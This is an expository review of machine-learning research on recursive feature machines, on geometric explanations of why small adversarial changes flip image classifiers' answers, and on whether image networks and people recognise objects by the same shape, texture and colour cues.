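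They then replaced the AGOP with their formula in the recursive feature machine (RFM). Average accuracy on the tabular tasks was 85.2%, compared with 85.1% for the AGOP and 83.7% without learned features. The success of RFMs is thus weak evidence for the ansatz in particular, since a rule derived from a different principle works about as well.

### Where recursive feature machines and networks part ways

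On clean arithmetic tasks, RFMs match networks' perfect accuracy and learn similar features. Pasternak (2025), in *K-Inverse-RFM*, a master's thesis posted in July 2026, found that this resemblance breaks down when some training labels are wrong. Both models learned arithmetic modulo 61 from half of all possible pairs of numbers. As Pasternak made more labels wrong, the networks' test accuracy stayed above 80%, while the RFMs' fell sharply. With 32% of the labels wrong, the gap was 68 percentage points.

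To locate the fault, Pasternak took the first-layer features of a network trained with 16% of its labels wrong and gave them to an ordinary kernel machine. The kernel machine was almost perfect at every noise level and did better than the network. It could handle wrong labels, so the fault was in how the AGOP learns features. One likely reason is that an RFM fits nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, before it calculates any gradients, whereas networks tend to learn the real pattern before they memorise errors.

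Uneven data also hurt RFMs much more than networks. When Pasternak drew training pairs at random with replacement, some appeared several times and others never, and RFMs overfitted the repeated pairs. Better features again closed the gap. With a more compact encoding of the numbers, networks still did better, but both models performed poorly on several tasks, and features explained only part of the difference.

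Pasternak's modified RFM transforms the labels before each fit and averages the AGOP over several rounds. It closed 64% of the label-noise gap on average. The thesis reports each model's best test score, which inflates all the results somewhat, but not enough to explain a gap of 68 points.

### What an average over the data can say about one input

In the example 2x₁ + x₂², the AGOP entry for x₂ is 4, but this is an average over inputs. The squared rate of change is 0 at x₂ = 0, where a small change to x₂ has practically no effect, and 36 at x₂ = 3. Squaring also discards the sign, so the entry doesn't show that raising x₂ raises the output when x₂ is positive and lowers it when x₂ is negative. Someone who wants to explain one output can instead use the gradient at that input, though it has problems of its own.

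The average can also combine inputs that matter for different examples. *xRFM* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a function that depends on x₁, x₃ and x₅ when x₀ is positive, and on x₉, x₁₁ and x₁₃ otherwise. A single AGOP marks all seven inputs as relevant, although no example uses more than four. The paper's method splits the data along the AGOP's leading direction, here x₀, and fits a separate RFM to each part. In records of New York taxi rides, the pickup location was important for predicting tips in one part of the data and less important in another.

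Networks can make such distinctions without any explicit split. Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, trained networks with one hidden layer on data from several clusters, each with its own predictive direction. Many neurons each specialised in one cluster. With one or two clusters, RFMs did about as well as the networks. As the number of clusters rose to 50, RFMs lost most of their advantage over an ordinary kernel, while the networks stayed ahead.

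The AGOP is an average over all examples, so it can hide differences between clusters. Suppose 25 clusters are equally common, and in each one the answer depends in the same way on a different input. All 25 inputs then have the same AGOP entry, so the matrix can separate them from inputs that never matter but cannot show which one matters for a given example. Abedsoltan and colleagues prove that in a case like this, even an RFM given the true AGOP needs a number of training examples that grows faster than any fixed power of the number of clusters. A suitable network needs only a fixed power. Their proof assumes that the network finds the best possible weights of limited size, which gradient descent may not do.

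*AGOP as Explanation* (Katakam, 2026) tested how well the average explains single images, using the diagonal of the AGOP as one fixed map of important pixels for every image. The images were 8 pixels wide, each with a four-pixel shape that determined the class, and the score measured the overlap between the marked pixels and the shape. When the shape stayed in one place and multiplied the brightness of a noisy background, the fixed map scored 0.337. Integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients between a blank image and the real one, scored 0.048. When the shape moved and turned from image to image, the fixed map scored 0.080, little better than a random map's 0.061, while integrated gradients scored 0.540. On more realistic scenes, where the relevant objects tended to occupy similar regions, the fixed map scored 0.149 and a random one 0.130.

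## Why can a change too small to see flip a network's answer?

Non-robust features may explain what an adversarial change contains, but not why such a small change is enough to flip the network's answer. Four other accounts propose geometric reasons. They treat a CIFAR-10 image as a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions, one for each number in the image. The points where the network's answer changes form its decision boundary, and an image is fragile if the boundary passes close to it. The accounts give different reasons why the boundary is so close.

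### Many tiny changes add up

Suppose a linear classifier has the weights w₁ to wₙ. If every input value moves by ε in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

With 3,072 inputs, an average weight size of 0.01 and a change of 8/255 per input, each input lowers the score by only about 0.0003 on average, but together they lower it by about 0.96. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel. If every weight has size 0.01, random changes would typically move the score by about 0.017, 55 times less.

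A fall of 0.96 flips the answer only if the score was already below 0.96, and the image's own evidence adds up over the same 3,072 inputs. Suppose a neutral image scores 0 and the values in a real image differ from neutral by *a* on average, in the direction that raises the score. The score is then 30.72 × *a*, and the change subtracts 30.72 × 0.031. The answer flips only if *a* is below 0.031, however many inputs there are. So a small change that adds up over many inputs can flip the answer only if the network also relies on patterns faint enough for the change to outweigh, like x₂ in the bell-curve example.

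In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) trace the linear account to 2015 work by Goodfellow and colleagues and raise another objection to it. Attacks that recalculate the gradient over many small steps work better than attacks that use it once. But in a linear network the gradient never changes, so recalculating it would not help.

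Measurements of the boundary also show that real networks are not linear enough for this account. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for the nearest boundary point to each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, then for the nearest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and continued in this way for 50 directions. A linear network with ten classes has only nine boundaries between the true class and the others, so at most nine such directions could reach one. In the real networks, the distance grew slowly with each direction, and in a standard network the changes became noticeable only beyond the fiftieth. Adversarial training moved the boundary further away and made it flatter. A more robust network should not have a flatter boundary if too much linearity were the whole problem.

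### The slope that training leaves unchecked

Photographs vary in only a few of the directions that pixel space allows. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) calculated in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* that 216 combinations of pixel values account for 95% of the variation in CIFAR-10 images. In this account, natural images lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Training checks the network's answers only on that surface, so the network's output can change steeply in other directions without causing training errors.

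A linear score with two inputs, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, shows how this can happen. Suppose x₂ is 0 in every training example. Gradient descent changes w₂ by an amount proportional to x₂, so w₂ keeps its random starting value. If w₂ started at 3 and training sets w₁ to 1, the example (1, 0) has a score of 1. Making the score negative by lowering x₁ alone takes a change of more than 1, but lowering x₂ by 0.34 is enough.

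Melamed and colleagues proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Let *d* be the number of inputs and ℓ the number of dimensions off the surface, and suppose that *k* of the *m* neurons are active for a given image. With high probability, the slope off the surface has a size of at least

√(kℓ / 2md)

If half the neurons are active and 2,856 of 3,072 dimensions lie off the surface, the slope is at least 0.48. Melamed and colleagues also proved that, under further conditions, a change off the surface flips the answer, and the same change does so for many images. Starting from smaller weights and using weight decay both make the network more robust to these changes. Weight decay helps because it shrinks weights like w₂, and fitting the data doesn't increase them again.

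The second theorem says little about networks of practical size. It requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)·ln(m²d), which for the figures above allows no more than eight hidden neurons. It also guarantees only that the change is no longer than

8√2 × score × (m/k′) × √(d/ℓ)

where k′ is the number of active neurons that favour the other class. With a score of 1 and a quarter of the neurons in that group, the limit is about 47. An input whose values are each about 1 in size has a length of 55, so the guaranteed change is hardly small. The limit stays the same as *d* grows, provided the proportions do too, while the length of the input grows, so the theorem becomes informative only for much larger inputs. The proofs also assume that the surface is flat and that only the first layer trains. On a curved surface, a direction that leads off it at one image may lie along it at another, so training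 could correct some of the slopes.

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) had earlier made the stronger claim that training creates steep slopes off the surface because they make the images easier to separate. Suppose the score at height z above the surface is g(x) + s·z, where g(x) is the score on the surface. The boundary, where the score is zero, is then at height −g(x)/s. If g(x) is 1 for a cat and −1 for a nearby dog, a slope of s = 20 puts the boundary 0.05 below the cat and 0.05 above the dog. The boundary can then follow the surface closely, with a shallow dimple at each group of examples, instead of cutting straight through it. In simulations with two or three inputs, the boundary first moved close to the surface and then formed these dimples.

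For photographs, Shamir and colleagues estimated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds it. They split each adversarial change into a part along the surface and a part off it, and also searched for changes that stayed on the surface. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tests each used only two classes.

| | Digits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
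|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a random change ÷ length of its surface part | 7.0 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| Length of an adversarial change ÷ length of its surface part | 3.7 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| Share of the effect due to the surface part | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Length needed on the surface ÷ length needed without limits | 3.6 | 6.2 | 5.7 |

Changes that stayed off the surface needed to be only 1% to 3% longer than unrestricted ones. Changes along the surface looked more meaningful. For example, the search recoloured an aeroplane and shortened its wings to turn it into a bird.

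These results support the idea that most of the effect comes from off the surface, but not that training prefers those directions. Most directions lead off the surface, so a gradient with no preference would give similar results. On digits and ImageNet, adversarial changes pointed off the surface less than random ones did, and on CIFAR-10 only slightly more. The other two rows mostly follow from how far the changes point off the surface. If the score is roughly linear near the image and the change follows the gradient, a ratio of 5.6 means that the surface part supplies (1/5.6)², or about 3%, of the effect. A change confined to the surface must then be 5.6 times as long to have the same effect. The measured values for CIFAR-10 are 4% and 6.2.

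Shamir and colleagues also offer a geometric explanation of the experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images that looked mislabelled. Suppose the first network's boundary lies ε below the cats. An adversarial change moves a cat 2ε down, past the boundary, and the experimenters relabel it "guacamole". The second network has to put its boundary above this altered image. If it leaves a gap of ε, its boundary is in the same place as the first network's, so the original cats are on the correct side.

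This account explains less well why attacks transfer between networks. If the steep slopes were left over from random starting weights, each network would have different ones, and a change made for one network would rarely fool another. Yet in Nakkiran's tests, more than half of the ordinary attacks fooled a second network. Shamir and colleagues call transfer the main open problem and hope that the common shape of the surface will explain it.

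Other work also suggests that the slopes are not arbitrary in practice. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) reports experiments on trained networks in which the slopes off the surface were highly informative. This was not guaranteed, because a 2020 theorem by Anders and colleagues, which the paper restates, implies that someone could alter those slopes almost at will without changing the network's output anywhere on the surface.

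### Features that overlap

Superposition offers a reason why slopes might be steep in particular directions. A layer's activations h are a sum of feature directions vᵢ, each multiplied by its feature's strength aᵢ. If every direction has length 1, a later layer can read feature j by multiplying h by vⱼ, which gives

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + sum over the other features of aᵢ·(vⱼ·vᵢ)

In superposition, a network represents features along overlapping directions, so its reading of one feature unavoidably includes small contributions from other active features. The sum of these contributions is called interference. On ordinary images few features are active, so interference stays small and the network can subtract a threshold to ignore it. An adversarial change can activate many features slightly, each with the sign that pushes the reading in the same direction.

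For example, 100 directions spread evenly through 20 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.2. If 99 features change by 0.05 each, the reading of the remaining one can rise by 99 × 0.05 × 0.2, or about 1. That feature now appears fully present, although its own value has not changed. The combined change has a length of about 0.5, and changing the feature itself by that much would raise its reading by only 0.5. Interference in one layer of this size therefore only doubles the effect, but Gorton and Lewis argue that the errors can build up from layer to layer.

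To test this, they trained small networks to compress 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They controlled the amount of superposition by varying how often features appeared in the data. When every feature is present in every example, the network does best by storing a few features without overlap, and when features are rare, it stores more of them in overlapping directions. Across 30 networks, an input change one tenth as long as the average input generally did more damage when there was more superposition, although the damage dipped where features had settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions.

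The reverse test used adversarial training, which reduced the number of features stored per dimension. The average interference in a standard network was about twice that in a robust one. But robust networks were often more robust than their level of superposition predicted, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

Nobody can yet control the amount of superposition in a full-sized image network, so Gorton and Lewis looked for indirect evidence in ResNet18, an 18-layer image network. They trained sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of directions chosen from a large set. The autoencoders made smaller errors on robust versions of ResNet18, as expected if those versions have less superposition. Adversarial images also activated more directions than ordinary ones. In the network's last stage, the average number of active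 directions rose from 126 to 351 under a many-step attack, but only to 128 under a single-step one.

The ResNet18 results can't show that less interference made the networks robust. A network that loses many non-robust features has fewer features to store, so it would also be easier to reconstruct. Losing those features could then be the cause of its robustness, with the drop in interference as a side effect.

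### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied overlaps they could read directly from the weights. The last layer of a classifier has one direction for each class, and the logit for a class measures how far the activations point along that direction. In their artificial task, each input value was evidence for one class, and the correct label was the class with the most evidence. The network had to pass this evidence through fewer dimensions than there were classes. They could recalculate the correct label after any change to the input, so they could tell whether a new answer was correct or a mistake.

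In this linear network, the most effective change for moving the answer from class j to class k is proportional to

Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

where W is the first layer's weight matrix and wⱼ and wₖ are the two class directions. The formula also changes evidence for unrelated classes if their directions overlap with wₖ − wⱼ. The changes that an attack actually found had a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the prediction, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. That match is less impressive than it looks, because the formula is the gradient of the difference between the two logits, and the attack follows a gradient too.

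When the input values were independent, networks with different random starting weights arranged their class directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred from one network to another. When some classes tended to occur in pairs, 33% transferred. When the data arranged all the classes in a circle, with neighbours tending to occur together, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% transferred. With as many dimensions as classes, the directions no longer overlapped, and none of 1,000 attempts succeeded.

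Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, image networks that work on patches, with a narrow layer just before the logits. They compared how an attack changed the logits of uninvolved classes with what the overlaps predicted. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with a two-dimensional layer and 0.16 with a ten-dimensional one. The two-dimensional network was also less accurate, at 59% compared with 89%. Part of the high correlation may come from the layer itself, because a change in two dimensions has few possible directions. The researchers claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

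### Did researchers misread the evidence for superposition?

Early evidence for superposition came partly from InceptionV1, an image network from 2014. Some of its neurons responded to seemingly unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for that network. Cammarata had helped find the best-known example, in which the network seemed to spread a car feature across a set of dog neurons and recover it in later neurons. On re-examination, no later neuron read that combination.

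Cammarata blames hard-to-interpret neurons on problems in the network's design, made worse by weak tools for studying neurons. Changing the design, while keeping the network's size and training data the same, raised the share of easily interpreted neurons in the last layer from almost none to 99–100%. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones used broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than packing unrelated things together. Cammarata describes the essay as informal and a working hypothesis, and people could disagree about what counts as one category.

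Some evidence points the other way. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers. The autoencoders revealed curve detectors that were not apparent from single neurons and split some mixed neurons into cleaner features. Cammarata's main examples come from late layers, so both could be right about different parts of the network.

A clean neuron also doesn't settle whether directions overlap. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can respond to several things without superposition, for example when features lie at right angles to one another but not along the neurons. ResNet18 computes 1,000 class logits from 512 dimensions, so its class directions can't all be at right angles, however clean its neurons are. Cammarata's argument therefore weakens the idea that middle layers are full of unrelated,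 interfering features more than it weakens the narrower account of overlapping class directions. If interference between unrelated features were the main cause of fragility, the redesigned InceptionV1 should be more robust than the original, so it would help to know whether it is.

### How much of the space does a network call "cat"?

Salvatore and colleagues start from the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to one class. They call it the network's perceptual manifold and define it as

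PM = { x in [0, 1]ᴰ such that p(c | x) > p₀ }

Here D is the number of input values, p(c | x) is the probability that the network gives class c, and p₀ is usually 0.9. To sample the set, they start from random noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels to raise the probability of the class until it passes 90%. They argue that if the "cat" set spreads in almost every direction, every photograph of a dog lies close to some image that the network calls a cat.

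Strictly, the set has all D dimensions in any ordinary network, because the probability changes smoothly and an image above 90% stays above it after a small enough change in any direction. It is more useful to know how widely the samples spread in each direction, which Salvatore and colleagues measure in two ways.

The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on along the principal directions of the samples:

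(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If two directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 2. If the two variances are 9 and 1, the ratio is 100/82, or about 1.2, because one direction has most of the variance.

The other measure, two nearest neighbours, compares each sample's distances to its closest and second-closest neighbours. In *d* dimensions, the chance that the second distance exceeds the first by a factor of more than μ is μ⁻ᵈ. For a factor of 1.1, that chance is about 15% in 20 dimensions and practically zero in 500. The measure needs a huge number of samples in high dimensions, so its large estimates are only lower limits.

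For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 95% accuracy, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, and the neighbour measure gave at least 500. The natural images of a class scored about 10 and 20 on the same two measures. On ImageNet, a standard network's participation ratio was above 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images.

Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks. Networks with higher accuracy under attack had lower-dimensional sets, and random noise had to move further to reach them. Even the most robust network had a participation ratio of about 250. Most samples looked like noise to people, but a few from the lowest-dimensional sets were recognisable, including a deer from a set with a participation ratio of 80.

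A simplified model shows how a set's dimension could affect its distance from a random point. If the set is an ellipsoid with *d* dimensions in a space of *D* dimensions, the average squared distance includes a term of (*D* − *d*)/6. When *D* = 3,072, that term is about 509 for *d* = 20 and 2 for *d* = 3,060. The ellipsoid's limited size increases the average squared distance further.

They found similar dimensions in CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a caption. For the set of images that matched "a photo of a bedroom", the participation ratio was above 135,000. A caption of random letters gave about the same result, so the figure seems to reflect how CLIP responds to arbitrary images rather than anything about bedrooms.

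The comparison with human perception is also uneven. The researchers use natural photographs to represent everything people would confidently call a cat, but people also recognise drawings and photographs covered in static. The threshold for CLIP was a similarity of 0.6, but ordinary photographs score about 0.3 against a vague caption, so the set of images above the threshold excludes photographs it should contain. A similar problem affects the robust CIFAR-10 networks, which give only 60% to 70% probability to test images they classify correctly. To reach the required 90%, the search must change the noise much more than it would for a standard network, which could account for part of the fall in dimension.

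### Do the samples just keep the dimension of the noise?

Each search started from noise that varied independently in all 3,072 values. With a million samples, the number used for CIFAR-10, pure noise would have a measured participation ratio of about 3,063. The standard network's samples had a ratio of about 3,060. The search stopped as soon as the probability reached 90%, and in the networks with the highest dimensions it had barely changed the noise by then, so the participation ratio stayed close to that of the starting images.

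The samples belong to the set, so the set does contain images that vary as widely as noise. But the measured dimension depends on where the search starts. If it started from photographs of dogs and needed only tiny changes to reach "cat", the samples would probably have about the same dimension as photographs of dogs. The correlation between dimension and distance also results partly from the method, because samples that have moved less keep more of the noise's dimension. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the distance measurement from natural images and got slightly shorter distances, but they did not measure dimension in that check.

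*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study by two of the same researchers, answers the objection better. The study started from a training image of another class and searched only a random cut, the set of images reachable from that image by combining *d* random directions. In three-dimensional space, a line and a plane usually meet because their dimensions add up to 3, while two lines usually miss each other because theirs add up to only 2. In the same way, if a random cut with *d* dimensions reliably meets a class's set, the set has an effective dimension of at least about 3,072 − *d*.

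For a standard CIFAR-10 network, cuts with fewer than 72 dimensions were enough to find an image with a 50% probability of the target class, so the effective dimension was above 3,000 for every class. The choice of starting images made no difference. This method doesn't measure the spread of the samples, so noise can't inflate the estimate, and the high dimension of standard networks is not just an artefact of the noise. However, the method measures how much of the view from the starting image the set fills. A closer set fills more of it, so a high figure partly reflects how close the set is.

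In 2022, Fort and colleagues found that networks with higher-dimensional sets were more robust to random noise and other image damage, the opposite of the later trend for adversarial changes. Wider networks and those trained on more data also had higher-dimensional sets. The two robustness trends could both hold, because a large set for the correct class helps keep an image inside it when random noise moves the image, while large sets for the wrong classes give an adversary more targets. So lowering the dimension is not a safe goal for every kind of robustness. Neither study changed the dimension directly to test its effect.

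### Which accounts fit together?

The four accounts are largely compatible. The interference account uses the same linear sum, but over overlapping features instead of pixels. The surface account describes where such sums can grow without causing training errors. Stevinson and colleagues expect changes that exploit interference to move images off the surface, because natural images don't activate features in those combinations. The perceptual manifold account describes the result across the whole space. If every image has a short path to every class, each class's set must pass close to every image, regardless of why the paths are short.

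Salvatore and colleagues see more of a conflict between their explanation and the one based on non-robust features. They argue that a robust network's whole perceptual manifold shrinks, and that ignoring a few features would not explain this. But if a network stopped using thousands of faint patterns, its inputs would have to change more before it gave a confident answer, which would also lower the measured dimension.

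The accounts conflict over where the steep slopes come from. Slopes that reflect patterns in the data should often match between networks, whereas those left over from random starting weights rarely should. Ordinary attacks on one network often fool others, which favours the data as the source, either through useful faint patterns or through overlaps that similar data produce. Leftover slopes may still make each network more fragile, and they could explain some of the attacks that fool only one.

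Weight decay could help separate the explanations. In the theory of Melamed and colleagues, it makes a network safer by shrinking leftover slopes. Stevinson and colleagues found that it also squeezes a network's activations into fewer dimensions, which forces more overlap. In their vision transformers without a narrow layer, raising weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0 reduced the effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6, and the correlation between the attacks and the overlaps rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Overlaps between classes therefore explained little about the attacks at the lowest setting, and weight decay may strengthen one source of fragility while removing another.

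## Do image networks and people recognise objects by the same cues?

To compare the cues that networks and people use to recognise objects, researchers remove or replace an object's outline, surface texture or colour, then compare the answers that networks and people give. These changes are larger than those in adversarial images, and anyone can see them. Adversarial images are made to fool a network, so they reveal little about the cues that networks and people use on ordinary pictures.

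Early work suggested the cues were much the same. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, found that networks trained only to recognise objects in photographs became sensitive to small differences in shape and could explain many human judgements about shape. But Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, filled silhouettes with textures from other objects and found that shape played some part in how a network classified human-made objects, but little or none for animals. In another test, they broke up the overall shape of objects and kept the local features. People's accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before.

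### A cat with elephant skin

The best-known experiment, which Geirhos and colleagues published in 2019, put shape and texture in direct conflict. They used style transfer, a method that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make images such as a cat with elephant skin. People mostly went by the shape. The four networks in the experiment leaned towards the texture and gave answers such as "elephant", according to Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*. Researchers summarise such results as a texture bias:

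texture bias = texture answers / (texture answers + shape answers)

A figure above 50% means that the network chose the texture's class more often than the shape's.

The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte told Quanta Magazine that this preference makes sense, because far more pixels carry texture than lie on an object's boundary. A square 100 pixels wide contains 10,000 pixels, of which only 396 are on its edge. The networks were also convolutional. They slide small filters across the image, so their first layers detect only local patterns. Texture is therefore probably easier for them to detect than shape.

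Burgert and colleagues find three faults in the experiment. First, style transfer carried over more than texture, so an image with a boat's shape and a chair's texture could also contain the chair's colours and pieces of its outline. Second, the texture covered the background as well as the object. Convolutional networks combine local evidence from the whole image, so this gave texture an advantage unrelated to any built-in preference. Third, people answered by clicking silhouette icons of the classes, which may have nudged them towards shape when they were unsure.

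### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured the remaining accuracy. They used 800 photographs from 16 everyday categories. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each photograph into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6-by-6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, also disrupted local shape, such as the outline of an ear. For texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and for colour, they converted the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second, then a burst of visual noise, and chose from a list of written names. The table gives the share of normal accuracy that remained after each change.

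| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

ResNet50, a 50-layer convolutional network, lost far more accuracy from the shuffling than from the smoothing. Shuffling leaves the texture inside each piece intact, so a network that relied almost entirely on texture should have lost little accuracy. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. The results for ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, were closer to people's, and those for a version of CLIP were closest.

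The drops for different cues are hard to compare because the changes were not equally severe. By the study's own measures, a filter with nearly the same settings left 52% of the texture, whereas the finer shuffling left only 18% of the shape. A stronger filter might have hurt ResNet50 much more. Comparing people and networks on the same change is safer, and here texture again matters more to the network. With smoothing, people lost 2% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet50 lost 20%. A ResNet50 had also classified most of the photographs with high confidence, so harder pictures might give a different balance between cues.

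### Preference without reliance

A network can favour texture when shape and texture conflict and still recognise objects well from shape alone. Suppose two viewers must tell cats from elephants. Let s be +1 for a cat's shape and −1 for an elephant's, and let t be the same for texture. Viewer A computes s + 3t and viewer B computes 3s + t, and each answers "cat" if the total is positive.

For a picture of a cat with elephant skin, A gets 1 − 3 = −2 and outputs "elephant", while B gets 3 − 1 = 2 and outputs "cat". A conflict test would give A a texture bias of 100% and B a bias of 0%. But if an experimenter removes the texture from a normal picture of a cat, so that t is 0, A gets 1 and B gets 3, and both are still right. Both are also right if only the texture remains, so a suppression test would find no difference between them.

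The conflict test measures which cue a viewer follows when shape and texture disagree, and the suppression test measures how well a viewer recognises objects when one cue is missing. Shape and texture nearly always agree in ordinary photographs, so the suppression test is closer to ordinary conditions, such as when part of an object is in shadow or out of focus. The conflict result matters more when a misleading texture is likely, as with a cat-shaped cushion.

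### Silhouettes, shading and broken outlines

Several studies from 2026 found that people still use shape much better than networks do. Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) reports on a paper in *iScience* in which Kato, He and colleagues compared people with more than 200 networks with varied designs and training. They altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became black silhouettes, some showed only a texture, such as fur with no outline, and some were filled with many small objects, which kept their inner details but destroyed the usual outline. No network reproduced people's pattern of results across all the conditions, and the networks consistently did worse than people on silhouettes. Networks sometimes labelled cats as a "crossword puzzle", according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026).

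A silhouette also lacks the shading that shows an object's depth. Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026), in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, tested whether the missing shading puts networks at a disadvantage. They rendered 100 digital models of objects from 12 angles and covered each view in turn with 100 textures from other pictures, which gave 120,000 images. A second set of the same size had flat textures with no shading. The background was always black, which avoided one of the faults in the 2019 experiment.

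Without shading, five networks chose the shape's class for 35% of images on average and the texture's class for 27%. They chose neither class for the other 38%. Texture bias excludes those images, so it was 27 / 62, or 44%, which means the networks slightly favoured shape on average. Adding shading raised the shape answers to about 46% and cut the texture answers to 19%.

People identified the shape in 87% of the flat images and 92% of the shaded ones. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers told people which cue to report but could not tell the networks. But even if every texture answer had counted as a correct shape answer, no network would have matched people.

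Shading also seems to help people and networks differently. People scored 95% with or without shading on typical views, where the object faced the viewer or stood in profile, but shading raised their accuracy from 85% to 94% when the object faced away. The networks gained 12 points on the typical views and 8 on the unusual ones. Cutler and colleagues infer that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional structure, whereas networks treat it as one more surface pattern, which helps most when their training photographs contained similar views. That fits the results, although people already did so well on typical views without shading that it could add little.

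Recognising a drawing with gaps in its lines requires joining separate pieces into one outline, which vision researchers call contour integration. Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues gave this task to 50 people and 1,038 networks, with 12 categories to choose from (*Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, presented at a conference in May 2026). Both groups identified the original colour photographs perfectly. On the broken outlines, people scored from about 20% to 80%, depending on how much of the outline remained, while most networks did only slightly better than the 8% expected from guessing. Some networks struggled even with complete outlines.

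People saw the most broken version of each picture first, then more complete ones until they could name the object, and these earlier glimpses may have given them an advantage over the networks. That seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, since most networks stayed near chance however complete the fragments were. Herzog and colleagues also found that how well a network recognised outlines seemed unrelated to how well it recognised objects in general, so good accuracy on photographs is no evidence that a network recognises outlines.

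### Do networks and people make the same mistakes?

Two viewers with equal accuracy may go wrong on different pictures. Error consistency measures whether they succeed and fail on the same ones more often than chance would produce:

error consistency = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement is the share of pictures that both viewers get right or both get wrong. A score of 1 means they always succeed or fail together, and 0 means they agree only as often as expected from their accuracies.

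Suppose the two viewers of cats and elephants see 100 cats, of which 80 are clear and both viewers get them right. In 10 others, the shape is faintly cat-like and the texture faintly misleading, with s = 0.2 and t = −0.1. Viewer A gets −0.1 and is wrong, while B gets 0.5 and is right. In the last 10, s = −0.1 and t = 0.2, so A is right and B is wrong. Each viewer is 90% accurate, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. They agree only on the 80 clear pictures, which gives an error consistency of (0.80 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about −0.11. The viewers have the same accuracy and the same result on the suppression test, even though they never misclassify the same picture.

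Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, compared people's and networks' mistakes on pictures distorted by blur, noise, low contrast and other changes. The same setting may be much harder for people with one distortion than with another, so the researchers ranked all 65 combinations of type and strength by how much each reduced people's accuracy. They grouped the combinations by difficulty and set aside the hardest group, where people could only guess. They measured error consistency and also how often two wrong answers to the same picture named the same class.

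When pictures were moderately distorted, convolutional networks made mistakes more like people's than vision transformers did, although the transformers were usually more accurate on clear pictures. Under severe distortion, the transformers' mistakes were more like people's, and the convolutional networks' error consistency with people was close to zero for blur and noise. Models trained on images and captions, such as CLIP, resembled people most consistently. Overall, no model agreed with people as well as people agreed with one another. But when the distortion was moderate, several models came close to the human level of agreement on which wrong answer they chose, so some pictures mislead people and networks in the same way.

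Only four people saw each distortion, so the human standard is uncertain. Similar mistakes also don't prove that networks and people use the same cues. Xu and colleagues point out that shape and texture usually go together, so a network that relies on texture could make the same errors under moderate distortion as a person who relies on shape. Their results for severe distortion, which removes most fine texture, are more revealing because the convolutional networks stopped resembling people.

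### Is the cause the network's design or its training?

In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Kayyam (2026) argues that convolutional networks miss overall shape because of their design. Their filters favour local detail, and pooling, which merges neighbouring activations, discards the exact positions that define an overall shape. Kayyam argues that more data or altered training images may change a network's behaviour but won't remove the cause, so researchers need new designs, such as ones with feedback between layers.

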